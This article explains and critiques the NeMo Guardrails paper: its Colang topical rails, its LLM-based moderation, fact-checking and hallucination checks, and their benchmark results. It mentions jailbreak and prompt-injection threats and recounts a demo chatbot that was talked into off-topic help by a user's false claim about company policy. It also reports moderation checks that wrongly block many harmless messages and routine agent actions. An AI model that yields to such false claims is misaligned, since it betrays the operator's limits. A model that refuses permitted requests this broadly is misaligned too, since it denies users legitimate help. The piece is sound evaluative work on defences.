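# The NeMo Guardrails paper (Rebedea et al., EMNLP 2023): programmable rails for language models

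## What the paper proposes: rules outside the model

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that has been trained on a great deal of text and continues or answers the text it receives. Companies that build chatbots on these models usually want the chatbot to do much less than the model can. The mechanisms that keep a model within such limits are called guardrails, or rails. *NeMo Guardrails* (2023), a paper by Traian Rebedea, Razvan Dinu, Makesh Narsimhan Sreedhar, Christopher Parisien and Jonathan Cohen of the chip maker NVIDIA, describes an open-source toolkit of the same name. Developers use it to write rails as explicit rules, which a separate program applies while the chatbot runs.

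NVIDIA released the toolkit before the paper came out. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia open-sources software to add guardrails to AI chatbots* (2023) reported the release on 25 April 2023, and Cohen, in NVIDIA's announcement, *Right on Track*, called the toolkit the product of several years' research. The authors posted their paper to the preprint server arXiv in October 2023. It appeared that December in the system demonstrations volume (pages 431–445) of EMNLP, a large annual conference on language processing, held that year in Singapore.

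A demonstration paper presents working software. The *EMNLP 2023 Call for System Demonstrations* (2023), from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), invited anything from early prototypes to production systems, especially open-source ones, and asked only that each come with a paper "describing the system". The track's prize was for the best demo, not the best paper, so the prize committee had to try the demos out. Admission was still competitive, with 52 of 203 submissions accepted, according to ACL's *Proceedings of the System Demonstrations* (2023). But nobody expected a large experimental study, and the evaluation in the NeMo Guardrails paper is modest by design, with results the authors call "initial".

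Rebedea and colleagues (2023) start from problems with customer-facing chatbots. Users can easily lead an LLM off topic. Models also make up facts (hallucination), and a malicious user can word a message to trick the model into harmful output (a jailbreak or prompt injection attack). *CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues, 2024), a later NVIDIA paper with three of the same authors, cites a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a car for one dollar.

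Part of the cause is how LLMs learn. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) explains that a raw model learns to predict the next piece of text on a web page, which is a different aim from following instructions helpfully and safely. Alignment training, which is further training to make a model more helpful and less harmful, narrows the gap. On tasks where the answer should have come entirely from the prompt (the text a model receives as input), GPT-3 invented information 41% of the time and the aligned version 21%. Those models are old, but their error rates show why a developer in 2023 might have wanted something more than training.

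The paper defines a rail as any mechanism that makes an LLM's output respect a constraint set by people. The constraint may concern safety, but it may also be to follow a fixed path through a conversation or keep to a certain style of language. An embedded rail is a constraint trained into the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or into a tuned prompt. A programmable rail is a constraint that a developer writes outside the model and that takes effect while the application runs.

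### One rule, five ways to impose it

A company may have a chatbot that answers questions about its products and must not discuss politics. Politics is one of the authors' examples, and NVIDIA still used it on the project's page in 2026.

Alignment training would build the rule into the model. Ouyang and colleagues used a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. First, a team of 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked competing answers from the model, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, the researchers trained the LLM to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The three stages used about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts, respectively. For the politics rule, contractors would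 write polite refusals to political questions and rank refusals above opinions. Rebedea and colleagues object that each new rail needs a large set of human ratings (though they note a variant in which an LLM supplies the feedback instead) and that users cannot easily change the result at runtime. For example, a newspaper that wanted to build a politics chatbot on the same model could not easily remove the refusals.

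Training can also teach a model to follow topic instructions in general. Sreedhar and colleagues generated 1,080 dialogues, each with written instructions about which topics to allow. They inserted off-topic user messages and gave a stock refusal as the right answer to those. They then trained a 43-billion-parameter NVIDIA model on the dialogues and tested it on conversations about banking, a subject they had kept out of the training set. The share of off-topic messages it refused rose from 23% to 99%. GPT-4 Turbo, without this training, refused 74%. All the models did worse when people wrote the off-topic messages. With a model trained this way, the company would still have to write the instruction about politics.

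Prompt tuning needs fewer resources than retraining a model and leaves the model's weights unchanged. In ordinary prompting, a developer puts words *P* before the user's input *X*, and the model produces an output *Y* with probability Pr(*Y* | *P*, *X*). In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) replaced those words with strings of numbers that need not correspond to any words. Training on labelled examples adjusts the numbers to make the right *Y* more probable. For a model with 11 billion weights, a tuned prompt five tokens long contained 20,480 numbers. A company could train a small prompt on political questions paired with refusals and product questions paired with answers, then attach it to a model that other companies share. Rebedea and colleagues also count this as an embedded rail, one specific to a single application. Although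 the rule can be stored outside the model, it is learned through training, and changing it requires training again.

Most developers would start more simply, by telling the model in the prompt not to discuss politics. The authors call prompting the most common way to add a *programmable* rail, so their main distinction puts the toolkit and a plain written instruction in the same category. The instruction takes almost no effort to add and works immediately. Its weakness is that only the model applies it, reading it along with everything else in the prompt, and some models comply better than others.

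*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well open-weight models keep to a role set by a written prompt. The prompts covered 21 roles, each with lists of allowed and forbidden behaviour and a fallback reply. The models then received exam questions unrelated to their roles. On the English questions, Qwen-3 (235B) refused 99% and Llama-3.3 (70B) refused 70%. When another model had rewritten the same questions to look like requests that fit the role, the refusal rates fell to 29% and 4%.

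Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, ran a similar exercise on newer models, using 30 invented companies whose policies they put in the prompt. In the five models where they compared the two cases, error rates were about 2% to 4% when a request involved one policy and 16% to 49% when it involved several. In most failures, the chatbot either gave both the information it should provide and the information it should withhold, or withheld both. The politics rule is therefore harder to follow when a customer asks how a candidate's tariff plan would change a product's price than when a customer asks whom to vote for. The chatbot should answer the tariff question by giving the current price without discussing the candidate.

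Classical dialogue managers avoid the problem by leaving almost nothing to the model. *Rasa* (Bocklisch, Faulkner and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical one. A classifier assigns each message an intent from a closed list of things a user might want, and a second component extracts details such as a place or a price. A tracker records the state of the conversation. A policy then chooses the next action from another predefined list, often sending a reply the developer wrote in advance. The Rasa team preferred these templates because, in 2017, they were easier and more reliable than generating sentences with a neural network.

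To keep a chatbot from discussing politics, the developer adds an intent for political questions, gives sample phrasings, and writes a training dialogue in which the chatbot responds with a fixed refusal. The chatbot will never voice a political opinion, because none of its prewritten replies contains one. It also can't do anything its designer didn't foresee. Rebedea and colleagues call these systems rigid and say they take a lot of human effort to design and update.

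NeMo Guardrails puts a program, the runtime, between the user and the LLM. The developer writes rules in Colang, a language NVIDIA designed as a mix of English and Python. For example, to keep a chatbot from answering political questions, the developer lists a few of them under a short standard phrase such as "ask about politics", and writes a rule that the chatbot's next step after such a question is "inform cannot answer". When a message arrives, the runtime uses the LLM to summarize it in a similar phrase, finds the matching rule, and uses the LLM again to write a reply that carries out the step.

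The toolkit combines dialogue management with prompting. It takes from dialogue managers the idea of a flow, a sequence of steps that the conversation should follow, and of a runtime that tracks where the conversation is. It uses prompting to interpret what users say and to word the replies. The LLM generalises from a handful of examples in its prompt, which replaces Rasa's trained classifier and most of its templates.

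Short standard phrases, called canonical forms, connect the LLM to the developer's flows. Older language systems derived these phrases from grammar rules written by experts. *Prompt Learning for Domain Adaptation in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Sreedhar and Parisien, 2022) dropped the formal grammar and specified them by hand, as a compromise between a terse label and a wordy paraphrase. In NeMo Guardrails, canonical forms serve the same purpose as intents, but intents are a closed list, whereas the LLM can generate a canonical form that the developer never wrote. If a flow exists for that form, the flow decides what happens next. If not, the LLM proposes a step by analogy, so a travel chatbot with a flow for booking bus tickets should be able to improvise a similar one for flights.

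Rasa has since moved in the same direction. Its original intent-based framework is in maintenance mode, and Rasa says that in the replacement, an LLM interprets what the user says while code enforces the rules.

### What the authors claim for programmable rails

Rebedea and colleagues claim three properties for their rails: they are user-defined, independent of the underlying LLM, and interpretable.

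The "user" in "user-defined" is the developer, not the person chatting with the model. The company decides that politics is off limits and can reverse the decision by editing a file, and the newspaper can write the opposite rule for the same model. The rules are independent because they belong to the application rather than to any one model, so the company could switch suppliers and keep them. Cohen said at the release that NVIDIA had designed the toolkit to work with all LLMs, including OpenAI's ChatGPT. The rails are interpretable because a person can open the file and read what should happen after a political question. A tuned prompt can't be read this way. Lester and colleagues looked for meaning in theirs and found none they could interpret, apart from traces of the labels they had used to initialise some of them.

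The NeMo Guardrails paper presents programmable rails as a supplement to the rails embedded in a model by alignment training, and recommends that developers use both. It advises against relying on the toolkit alone where that can be avoided, especially for safety. NVIDIA's technical post on release day had also described the approach as "highly complementary" to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the politics chatbot example, the model's maker has presumably already trained it not to help with building weapons, so the company needn't write that rule again. The company does need its own rule to keep the chatbot from discussing elections, because no model maker has a reason to train in one company's preference.

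The paper makes a somewhat bolder claim about controlling topics. The authors consider the toolkit a viable way to build task-oriented chatbots without extra mechanisms, since nobody can train a custom model for every task and subject a business might want to control.

The paper divides rails into two families, topical and execution. Topical rails control what the chatbot will talk about and what path the conversation takes, and the politics rule is one of them. Execution rails call Python code during the conversation. That code could do almost anything, but the authors concentrate on safety checks, which test whether a reply agrees with its source, whether the model is making something up, and whether a user's message or a drafted answer is acceptable. NVIDIA has also classified rails in other ways. Its April 2023 announcement listed topical, safety and security guardrails, and by 2026 it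 listed five types according to where in the process they act, using "execution rail" in a narrower sense than the paper does.

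## Topical rails: how they steer a conversation and how they scored

To build a topical rail in Colang (NVIDIA's later documentation says "dialog rail"), a developer writes canonical forms for the things users are likely to say, gives sample messages for each, and adds dialogue flows that set out what should happen next. The rule against politics can be this short:

```
define user ask about politics
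  "Who should I vote for?"
  "Is the president doing a good job?"

define flow
  user ask about politics
  bot inform cannot answer
```

NVIDIA's *Topical Rails*, a guide for developers, uses the same pattern to stop a company chatbot from giving cooking advice. The flow's last line, "inform cannot answer", is also a canonical form, but for a chatbot message. The developer can add sample wordings for it or let the LLM generate the wording.

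The toolkit stores the user forms, bot forms and flows in a vector database, which represents each text as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. This lets the runtime quickly find the stored texts closest in meaning to a new one, which it uses as examples in its prompts.

### From a message to a reply

Suppose a customer asks the company's chatbot which party has the better economic plan. The runtime first works out what kind of message this is. It finds the stored messages most similar to the customer's and puts them in a prompt with their canonical forms. The LLM continues the pattern by writing a canonical form for the customer's message, which should be "ask about politics". The paper's sample prompt comes from a chatbot that answers questions about a US jobs report. It contains general instructions, a sample conversation, the five most similar stored messages and the current conversation.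 In that chatbot, a question about how many people were unemployed in March becomes "ask about headline numbers".

The examples in the prompt make the LLM more likely to use the developer's phrases, but unlike a classifier with a closed list of intents, it may still write a different one.

The runtime then determines the next step. If one of the developer's flows matches the canonical form, the runtime takes the step from that flow without calling the LLM. According to NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide*, asking the LLM for a next step is itself a flow, with a priority of 0.9, and the developer's flows take precedence because their default priority is 1. For the political question, the next step is "inform cannot answer".

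Finally, the runtime asks the LLM to write a reply that carries out the step. It searches again for similar examples, this time of chatbot replies, and adds relevant passages from the company's documents if the developer has supplied any. The authors turn off randomness in the LLM's word choice for the canonical form and the next step, but increase it for the reply.

NVIDIA's guide gives an example of what a flow can add to a plain instruction. A demonstration chatbot with general instructions to answer questions about a company refused to explain how to cook an apple pie. It started to cooperate when the user claimed that company policy allowed cooking in the kitchen and included two apple pie recipes. After the guide added a cooking flow with two sample questions, both about pasta, the chatbot refused the same message. This is one example, chosen by the vendor, but it shows how the work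 is divided. The flow made the chatbot refuse, but the LLM wrote the refusal, which still agreed that the company lets staff cook in the kitchen.

When a message matches no flow, the runtime prompts the LLM to generate the next step, using similar flows as examples. If a customer tries to book a flight through the travel chatbot that has the bus-ticket flow, the LLM might label the message "request flight booking", which no flow mentions. The runtime then searches for the five most relevant flows, which should include the one for buses, and puts them in the prompt. If the bus flow begins by asking where the customer is going, the LLM will probably begin the same way.

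Older dialogue managers lacked this flexibility, but it takes some control away from the developer. A developer's rule applies only when the LLM has written the canonical form that the rule mentions. A chatbot for a company that sells only bus tickets might start taking a booking that nobody can fulfil. If the LLM labels a political question "ask about tariffs", the politics flow doesn't start, and the chatbot will refuse only if the LLM notices that the question resembles the ones in that flow.

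### The banking and chit-chat tests

To measure how often the LLM gets this right, Rebedea and colleagues used two datasets of user messages labelled by intent. The chit-chat set covers small talk and has 76 intents, and the banking set covers customer service at a bank and has 77. The researchers turned every intent into a canonical form, wrote a simple flow for it and stored labelled messages as examples. They tested on at most three messages per intent, for a total of 226 in chit-chat and 231 in banking.

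The table gives the banking results as the share of messages for which the LLM produced the expected canonical form and the expected next step. The first two models are from OpenAI, and the others are open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. All are now several generations old.

| Model | Stored examples per intent | Canonical form, exact match | Next step, exact match | Canonical form, similarity match | Next step, similarity match |
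|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | all | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| text-davinci-003 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.73 | – | – |
| text-davinci-003 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 | – | – |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | all | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| llama2-13b-chat | all | 0.76 | 0.78 | – | – |
| falcon-7b-instruct | all | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| dolly-v2-3b | all | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

On chit-chat, which was easier, text-davinci-003 scored 0.89 for the canonical form and 0.90 for the next step, and llama2-13b-chat scored 0.02 lower on both.

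Oddly, gpt-3.5-turbo scored half as well as text-davinci-003 on banking. Rebedea et al. explain that it produced a wider variety of canonical forms, even when given examples. Similarity matching corrects for this by replacing a phrase that is not on the developer's list with the nearest one that is, provided the two are close enough in meaning, as NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.evaluate.evaluate_topical* describes. The model's score then rises from 0.38 to 0.73, so about a third of its answers had been rewordings of the right one. In a live chatbot without such matching, a reworded form would still fail to trigger its flow. Matching also makes canonical forms more like intents, because it maps the LLM's free phrasing back onto a fixed list.

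The reported accuracy scores can't establish how much each of the three steps contributes. Rebedea and colleagues conclude that each step "offers an improvement in performance" because accuracy rises from the canonical form to the next step (and, on chit-chat, to the reply). But these scores measure different outputs of the same process. Testing a step's contribution would have required an ablation, which means removing the step and checking whether the final result gets worse, and they didn't do one. The design also makes it hard for the later score to be lower, because when the canonical form is right, the developer's flow automatically supplies the right next step.

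The LLM can generate the wrong canonical form and still get the next step right. Suppose a customer asks why a top-up didn't go through, and the dataset's expected form is "failed top-up". If the LLM writes "ask about unsuccessful top-up", that counts as an error in the test. But no flow has that name, so the runtime shows the LLM the five most relevant flows, probably including the one for failed top-ups, and the LLM can copy its next step. If the LLM instead writes "reverted top-up", which is another intent in the same dataset, the runtime follows the wrong flow without showing the LLM the alternatives.

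The table fits this explanation. In the four models scored both with and without similarity matching, accuracy without matching rises by five to eight points between the canonical form and the next step. The rise is at most two points when matching is used, presumably because matching has already corrected most of the reworded forms.

The test also used only 231 messages, so a score around 0.8 has a margin of error of about five points either way, and the one-point difference between text-davinci-003 and llama2-13b-chat is too small to show which is better. Small changes in set-up may affect scores by more than that. For dolly-v2-3b on chit-chat, the paper gives a canonical-form accuracy of 0.65, while NVIDIA's documentation page for the same tests, *Evaluate NeMo Guardrails Library Performance*, gives 0.80.

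The effect of stored examples is much too large to be due to chance. With one example per intent instead of all of them, text-davinci-003 scored 27 points lower on the canonical form. Rebedea et al. recommend storing at least three per intent, but with three the model still scored 12 points lower than with all of them.

### What a trained classifier does on the same data

The paper has no baseline for these scores. Rebedea et al. neither asked the LLMs to pick an intent without the toolkit nor trained an ordinary classifier on the same examples. Other researchers have done both, although it takes some work to see that they used the same data.

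For the banking set, Rebedea and colleagues cite *NLU++* (Casanueva, Vulić and colleagues, 2022). That dataset doesn't fit, because its banking part has 48 intents, not 77, and its messages average more than two intents each. NVIDIA's documentation links instead to BANKING77, an older dataset of 13,083 customer queries, each with one of 77 intents. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues, 2020) introduced it. Both datasets come from the company PolyAI, which distributes them from one online repository, and this may explain the wrong citation.

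BANKING77 averages about 170 queries per intent, so "all" stored examples can mean far more than a developer would write by hand. Someone who writes three sample questions per topic should expect results closer to the three-example row. A developer with 170 labelled queries per intent could also train a classifier. In 2020, Casanueva and colleagues reached 93.7% by fine-tuning BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards. A lighter classifier, which trains in minutes on a laptop, reached 85.2% with ten examples per intent and 90.6% with thirty. With every example available, text-davinci-003 reached 77%, or 82% with similarity matching, though NVIDIA tested it on 231 messages and the classifiers were scored on the full test set.

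Trained classifiers have barely improved since, perhaps because there is little room left for improvement. *DeepOpen* (2026) lists results between 93.9% and 94.9%. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) reports 95.0% for a fine-tuned model on a sample of 616 queries.

Prompting alone does worse, even with recent models. Rida (2026), in *TRACER*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the names of the 77 intents and measured 81.0% on the test set. The best prompted language model in Rafe and Das's comparison scored 82.5%. This is partly because some of the intents overlap, as Casanueva and colleagues acknowledge, and the names alone don't show how the people who labelled the data separated them.

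Results that NVIDIA added in March 2024 make the toolkit look better than the 2023 scores do. Google's text-bison wrote the right canonical form for 85% of the banking messages in the standard set-up and 91% in a variant that uses a single call. Given stored examples, this older LLM outscored much newer ones that had only the names. The example search therefore seems to help, and it can bring a prompted model within a few points of a trained classifier without any training.

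These figures don't measure how well a topical rail keeps a chatbot off a forbidden subject. Every test message belonged to an intent with its own flow. The tests included no off-topic questions and no disguised requests like the apple pie customer's. BANKING77 also consists of single queries, so it can't test whether a chatbot stays on a path over several turns, which is the problem the paper opens with.

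### The price of three calls

The runtime needs the canonical form before it can generate the next step, so it calls the LLM several times in a row. Rebedea and colleagues put the delay and the cost at about three times those of a normal call, and the long prompts with examples add a little more.

That overhead applies when the LLM handles all three steps, but the runtime can skip one call when a flow supplies the next step. In the apple pie example, the LLM took 1.05 seconds to write the canonical form and 1.00 second to write the refusal. Two safety checks, one on the user's message and one on the reply, added about one second, for a total of 3.04 seconds.

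Rebedea et al. wrote that they were investigating whether a single call could produce the canonical form, the next step and the reply together. NVIDIA's documentation has since reported that one call does about as well as separate calls in most cases. On the banking dataset, text-davinci-003 scored 0.75 for the canonical form with one call and 0.77 with separate calls, which is well within the margin of error. A later OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, did better with one call, scoring 0.81 compared with 0.73 for separate calls.

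The single-call results are the closest thing to a test of the three-step method, and they give no reason to use separate calls. The LLM still writes a canonical form and a next step before the reply, so the results don't show that the steps themselves are useless. Shortening the prompt helped more than either arrangement, and with a compact version both OpenAI models reached 0.86. The scores in the 2023 table therefore depended a good deal on how well one particular prompt suited each model.

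### Colang and the runtime today

NVIDIA has since rewritten Colang. Version 2.0, which moved to beta with release 0.9.0 of the toolkit, can run several flows in parallel and match patterns in the stream of events, and its syntax is closer to Python. The release announcement, reproduced in NewReleases' *Release v0.9.0*, predicted that Colang 2.0 would leave beta and become the default in release 0.11.0. The toolkit has now reached version 0.25.0, released on 19 November 2026 according to pepy.tech's download statistics page, *nemoguardrails*, but NVIDIA's *Colang 2.0 Guide* still describes the new language as a beta. The older Colang, in which the politics rule above is written, remains the default.

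The toolkit no longer needs Colang for much of what it does. It now has two engines. LLMRails is the full runtime, with flows and the three-step process. IORails, which NVIDIA added as an optional engine in version 0.21.0 according to the *Release Notes*, only checks the user's message, the model's reply, and the model's use of outside tools. It calls each check directly instead of through a Colang flow, and it doesn't support dialog rails.

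In return, IORails offers speed. It can run several checks at once, and it can let the model start a reply while the checks on the user's message are still running, then discard the reply if a check fails. The three-step process can't overlap its calls this way because each call needs the previous call's result.

The default engine depends on how a developer starts the toolkit. NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support* recommends an entry point that uses IORails if it supports the developer's configuration and LLMRails otherwise. The toolkit's server uses LLMRails unless the developer changes a setting. Any configuration with dialog rails runs on LLMRails by default, so the flows in the 2023 paper still work, but without the faster IORails engine. On IORails, a company that wants to keep its chatbot off politics can check each incoming message with a model that NVIDIA trained for topic control, but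 it can't write a flow for what the chatbot should do next.

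## Moderation and fact-checking rails: how they work and how they scored

The 2023 paper already described execution rails that check the user's message and the model's reply. A Colang flow calls each check and determines what happens with the result. Rebedea and colleagues supply ready-made checks, each of which prompts an LLM with a yes/no question.

### Two questions about every exchange

Suppose a visitor asks the company's chatbot to write a threatening letter to a neighbour. Before the chatbot replies, the runtime asks an LLM whether the message would lead a language model to break its moderation policies. If the LLM answers yes, the chatbot tells the visitor that the message breaks the rules. Otherwise, the application drafts a reply as usual, and the runtime asks an LLM whether the draft is lawful, ethical and harmless to everyone. The visitor sees the draft only if the answer is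 yes.

Neither prompt defines the moderation policies or harm, so the LLM has to rely on its alignment training, which is why the paper assigns the job to a "powerful, well-aligned LLM". The second prompt also omits the visitor's message, so the LLM might have to judge a reply like "Yes, that would work" without the message it answers. Developers can rewrite both prompts to match their own standards.

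The paper's appendix includes the code for the output check. According to the accompanying text, the function returns True when a reply breaks the rules, but the code returns False in that case. The text seems to be wrong, because the corresponding flow stores the result as "allowed" and deletes the reply if the value is False.

A bigger problem is that the code searches for the letters "no" anywhere in the LLM's answer, so "Yes, nothing here is harmful" would block an acceptable reply. "I cannot judge this" would also block it, because "cannot" contains "no", while "I can't judge this" would let it through. Such answers may have been rare, since the prompt asks for a plain yes or no.

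According to NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check*, the current guide to these rails, "yes" now means block in both checks, and the toolkit treats an empty answer as unsafe by default. Empty answers are a particular risk with reasoning models, which can use up the output limit on reasoning before they answer yes or no. The toolkit then blocks a message that may be harmless. The default limit is 1,024 tokens, and NVIDIA advises developers to set one that leaves room for both the reasoning and the answer.

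### The test on 200 prompts

To test moderation, Rebedea and colleagues took 100 harmful and 100 helpful prompts from datasets published by Anthropic. The harmful prompts were sampled from those that people had given the highest rating, on a scale of 0 to 4, for how well they drew inappropriate responses out of language models. A refusal by the model itself also counted as blocking.

| Model | Checks | Harmful prompts blocked | Helpful prompts blocked |
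|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | none | 24% | 0% |
| text-davinci-003 | input | 87% | 3% |
| text-davinci-003 | input and output | 97% | 5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | none | 93% | 0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | input and output | about 99% | 2% |

Without the checks, text-davinci-003 answered most of the harmful prompts. The input check stopped most of these, and adding the output check stopped 10 of the remaining 13 but also blocked two more helpful prompts. gpt-3.5-turbo had much less room to improve because it already refused all but seven of the harmful prompts on its own.

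The percentages are rough because the test used only 100 harmful prompts. The stronger model's improvement from 93% to 99% comes from about six prompts. The 95% interval is about 86% to 97% for the lower score and about 95% to 99.8% for the higher one. The slight overlap doesn't rule out a real improvement, since the same prompts presumably went through both set-ups and checks should only add to what the model refuses on its own.

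The paper also concludes that using both checks is more robust than using either one alone, but its results support only part of this. With text-davinci-003, the two checks together did better than the input check alone. The paper gives no result for the output check alone with either model, so that check might have done nearly as well by itself. This would matter to a developer who pays for an extra LLM call with every check.

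### Lower scores in NVIDIA's documentation

NVIDIA's documentation lists much lower scores for the same two models on prompts from the same Anthropic datasets. In a test dated June 2023, four months before the paper appeared, text-davinci-003 blocked 80% of harmful prompts and gpt-3.5-turbo blocked 70%. The second figure is especially odd, since in the paper gpt-3.5-turbo blocked 93% without any checks. The documentation doesn't explain the gap.

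A difference in how the tests chose prompts may explain this, though that is an inference. The paper used the highest-rated harmful prompts, whereas NVIDIA sampled at random, and some of the random prompts may have been too mild for the LLM to flag.

Second, the tests may have counted different things. NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.evaluate.evaluate_moderation*, the reference page for the evaluation tool, says the tool records whether each check flagged a prompt, and doesn't mention refusals by the model itself. If the checks miss 30% of harmful prompts and gpt-3.5-turbo refuses 93% of those, only about 2% of harmful prompts would get an answer, which is close to the paper's result. But the same calculation for text-davinci-003, which refuses only 24% by itself, gives about 85% blocked instead of 97%, so refusals can't explain the whole gap.

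The documentation also shows that a model asked about harmful text may return an error instead of a yes or no. When NVIDIA added Google's gemini-1.0-pro in March 2024, the model blocked 63% of the harmful prompts, and another 36% produced an error. NVIDIA reported the errors separately because it wasn't clear whether they should count as successful moderation.

### When most messages are harmless

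Half the prompts in the paper's test were harmful, a much larger share than most companies get from their customers. When nearly all messages are harmless, even a low false positive rate can mean that many of the blocked messages were harmless.

NVIDIA published a more realistic test in January 2024 using ToxicChat. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, this dataset consists of real messages that people sent to a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna. Of the 10,165 messages, 730 (about 7%) were harmful.

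The toolkit's input check had a recall of 0.85, so it blocked about 620 of the harmful messages. Its precision was only 0.16, so 84% of the messages it blocked were harmless. It blocked about 3,300 harmless messages in all, more than a third of the total. NVIDIA also tried Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to classify content as safe or unsafe. It blocked only about 160 harmless messages, but it caught just 44% of the harmful ones.

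The pattern was similar on a set of 1,680 messages from OpenAI, about a third of them harmful. The toolkit's check caught 88% of the harmful messages and blocked nearly half of the harmless ones. Llama Guard caught 66% and blocked roughly a tenth of the harmless ones.

In the paper, the checks blocked only 2% to 5% of helpful prompts. The ToxicChat results don't directly contradict this, because NVIDIA used a different model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and a longer prompt that lists what to block. The current version of that prompt, in the *LLM Self-Check* guide, tells the LLM to block any message that contains code, asks it to impersonate someone or contains garbled language. People trying out a chatbot do all of these things for innocent reasons, so the list may have caused many of the false positives. NVIDIA called the check "overly defensive" and promised to test other prompts, but its documentation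 still gives only this result for ToxicChat.

Even at the error rates reported in the paper, about four in ten blocked messages would be harmless on ToxicChat's mix of messages. A check that blocked 97% of harmful messages and 5% of harmless ones, as text-davinci-003 did with both checks, would stop about 710 harmful messages and 470 harmless ones.

### Checking facts and catching inventions

The fact-checking rail is for chatbots that answer from documents, such as a company's product manuals. The runtime prompts an LLM to judge whether the relevant passage entails the drafted reply, meaning that the reply's claims follow from the passage. The LLM is supposed to base this judgment on the passage alone. If the result is no, the developer can have the chatbot say that it doesn't know. Because the rail checks the reply only against the passage, it doesn't catch mistakes in the passage itself.

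Rebedea and colleagues tested the fact-checking rail on MS MARCO, a collection of questions with source passages and correct answers. To create unsupported answers, they had text-davinci-003 rewrite the correct ones to look similar but no longer match the passage. Both text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo classified about 80% of the answers correctly.

A fact-checking rail that averages 80% accuracy can still reject many supported answers. In a November 2023 test with 100 supported and 100 unsupported answers, NVIDIA found that gpt-3.5-turbo accepted 76% of the supported answers and text-davinci-003 accepted 70%. A chatbot that withheld every answer the check rejected would lose 24% to 30% of its supported answers. Both models were better at spotting unsupported answers, with gpt-3.5-turbo catching 89% and text-davinci-003 catching 93%. The paper, however, describes gpt-3.5-turbo as the better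 of the two at this. In the same test, gemini-1.0-pro reached 92.5% overall, and AlignScore, a model trained to compare answers with evidence, reached 88.5%.

The hallucination rail checks answers that the chatbot gives from memory. The runtime asks the LLM the same question several times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary, then uses an LLM to judge whether one answer agrees with the rest. If the model has learned a fact, its answers should stay the same, while invented details tend to change. The check won't detect a mistake that the model repeats every time. In the paper's example, the chatbot still shows the answer but adds a warning that it may be wrong.

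The test of this rail used 20 questions with a false premise, such as when the undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico was established. text-davinci-003 alone detected none of the unanswerable questions, and the rail caught 70% of them. gpt-3.5-turbo alone detected 65%. The body of the paper gives 95% for gpt-3.5-turbo with the rail, but the appendix reports a gain of 25 points, which would make 90%, the figure NVIDIA also lists. The two figures differ by one question.

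A more serious weakness is that every question had a false premise, so the test couldn't measure how often the rail casts doubt on a correct answer. A rail that flagged every answer would have scored 100%. Red Hat's *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026) warns about the same problem in safety tests that contain only risky prompts. False premises also suit this method well, since there is no true answer for the model to repeat.

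### Outside tests of the toolkit

Later outside tests of the toolkit come from vendors with their own products. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kuamr, Birur et al., 2025) compared NeMo Guardrails, running with gpt-4o-mini, with other systems, including one from the researchers' employer, Enkrypt AI. On five sets of adversarial prompts, the toolkit had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) between 0.84 and 0.98, near the top on most of them.

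The toolkit did less well with harmless prompts. On a set chosen to resemble harmful requests, it scored 0.640, while gpt-4o, asked directly to moderate, scored 0.871. If all the prompts in that set were harmless, as the description implies, the toolkit allowed just under half of them and gpt-4o about three quarters. By the same reasoning, the toolkit allowed about 75% of a set of ordinary user requests and gpt-4o about 99%. Part of the difference may come from the models, since the toolkit used gpt-4o-mini, which is smaller than gpt-4o. But this test, run by a competitor with a newer model, shows the same trade-off as the ToxicChat results.

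*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) reports a far worse result. Yang developed a rival tool, available under a commercial licence, that checks the actions of AI agents, such as running a command or deleting a file. For comparison, Yang gave the toolkit's input check a custom prompt that asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, whether an action was safe. On 300 actions that Yang had put together, the check blocked all the dangerous ones but also 96.2% of the safe ones, and on a second set of 630 actions it blocked 98.4% of the safe ones. The blocked actions included routine developer commands.

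Yang blames the toolkit's design, arguing that NVIDIA built the input check for chatbots, where an unnecessary refusal does little damage. However, when Yang asked DeepSeek-V3 directly, with a different prompt, it wrongly flagged only 7.5% of the safe actions in the first set and missed 2.3% of the dangerous ones. The model was the same, so the cause is more likely the prompt or the way the toolkit read the answers. For example, the toolkit would produce results like these if it blocked an action whenever it couldn't find a yes or no, as it does when an answer is empty. That is speculation, but a check that blocks almost every action needs debugging before anyone uses it to judge the design. The result also doesn't show how often the check would misfire in a chatbot.

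In September 2026, Red Hat, which sells a platform for deploying the toolkit, tested two checks that don't use an LLM. The test used a roughly even mix of safe prompts and attempts to manipulate a model. Hand-written text patterns caught only 17% of the manipulation attempts. A classifier based on DeBERTa, a language model small enough to run on a laptop, caught 82% and blocked about 2% of the safe prompts. The classifier typically took 45 milliseconds per prompt, whereas the toolkit's LLM-based checks took about a second in the test by Kuamr and colleagues. Both of Red Hat's checks ran inside NeMo Guardrails, so a score reported for the toolkit reflects the check the developer chose.

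### Trained safety classifiers

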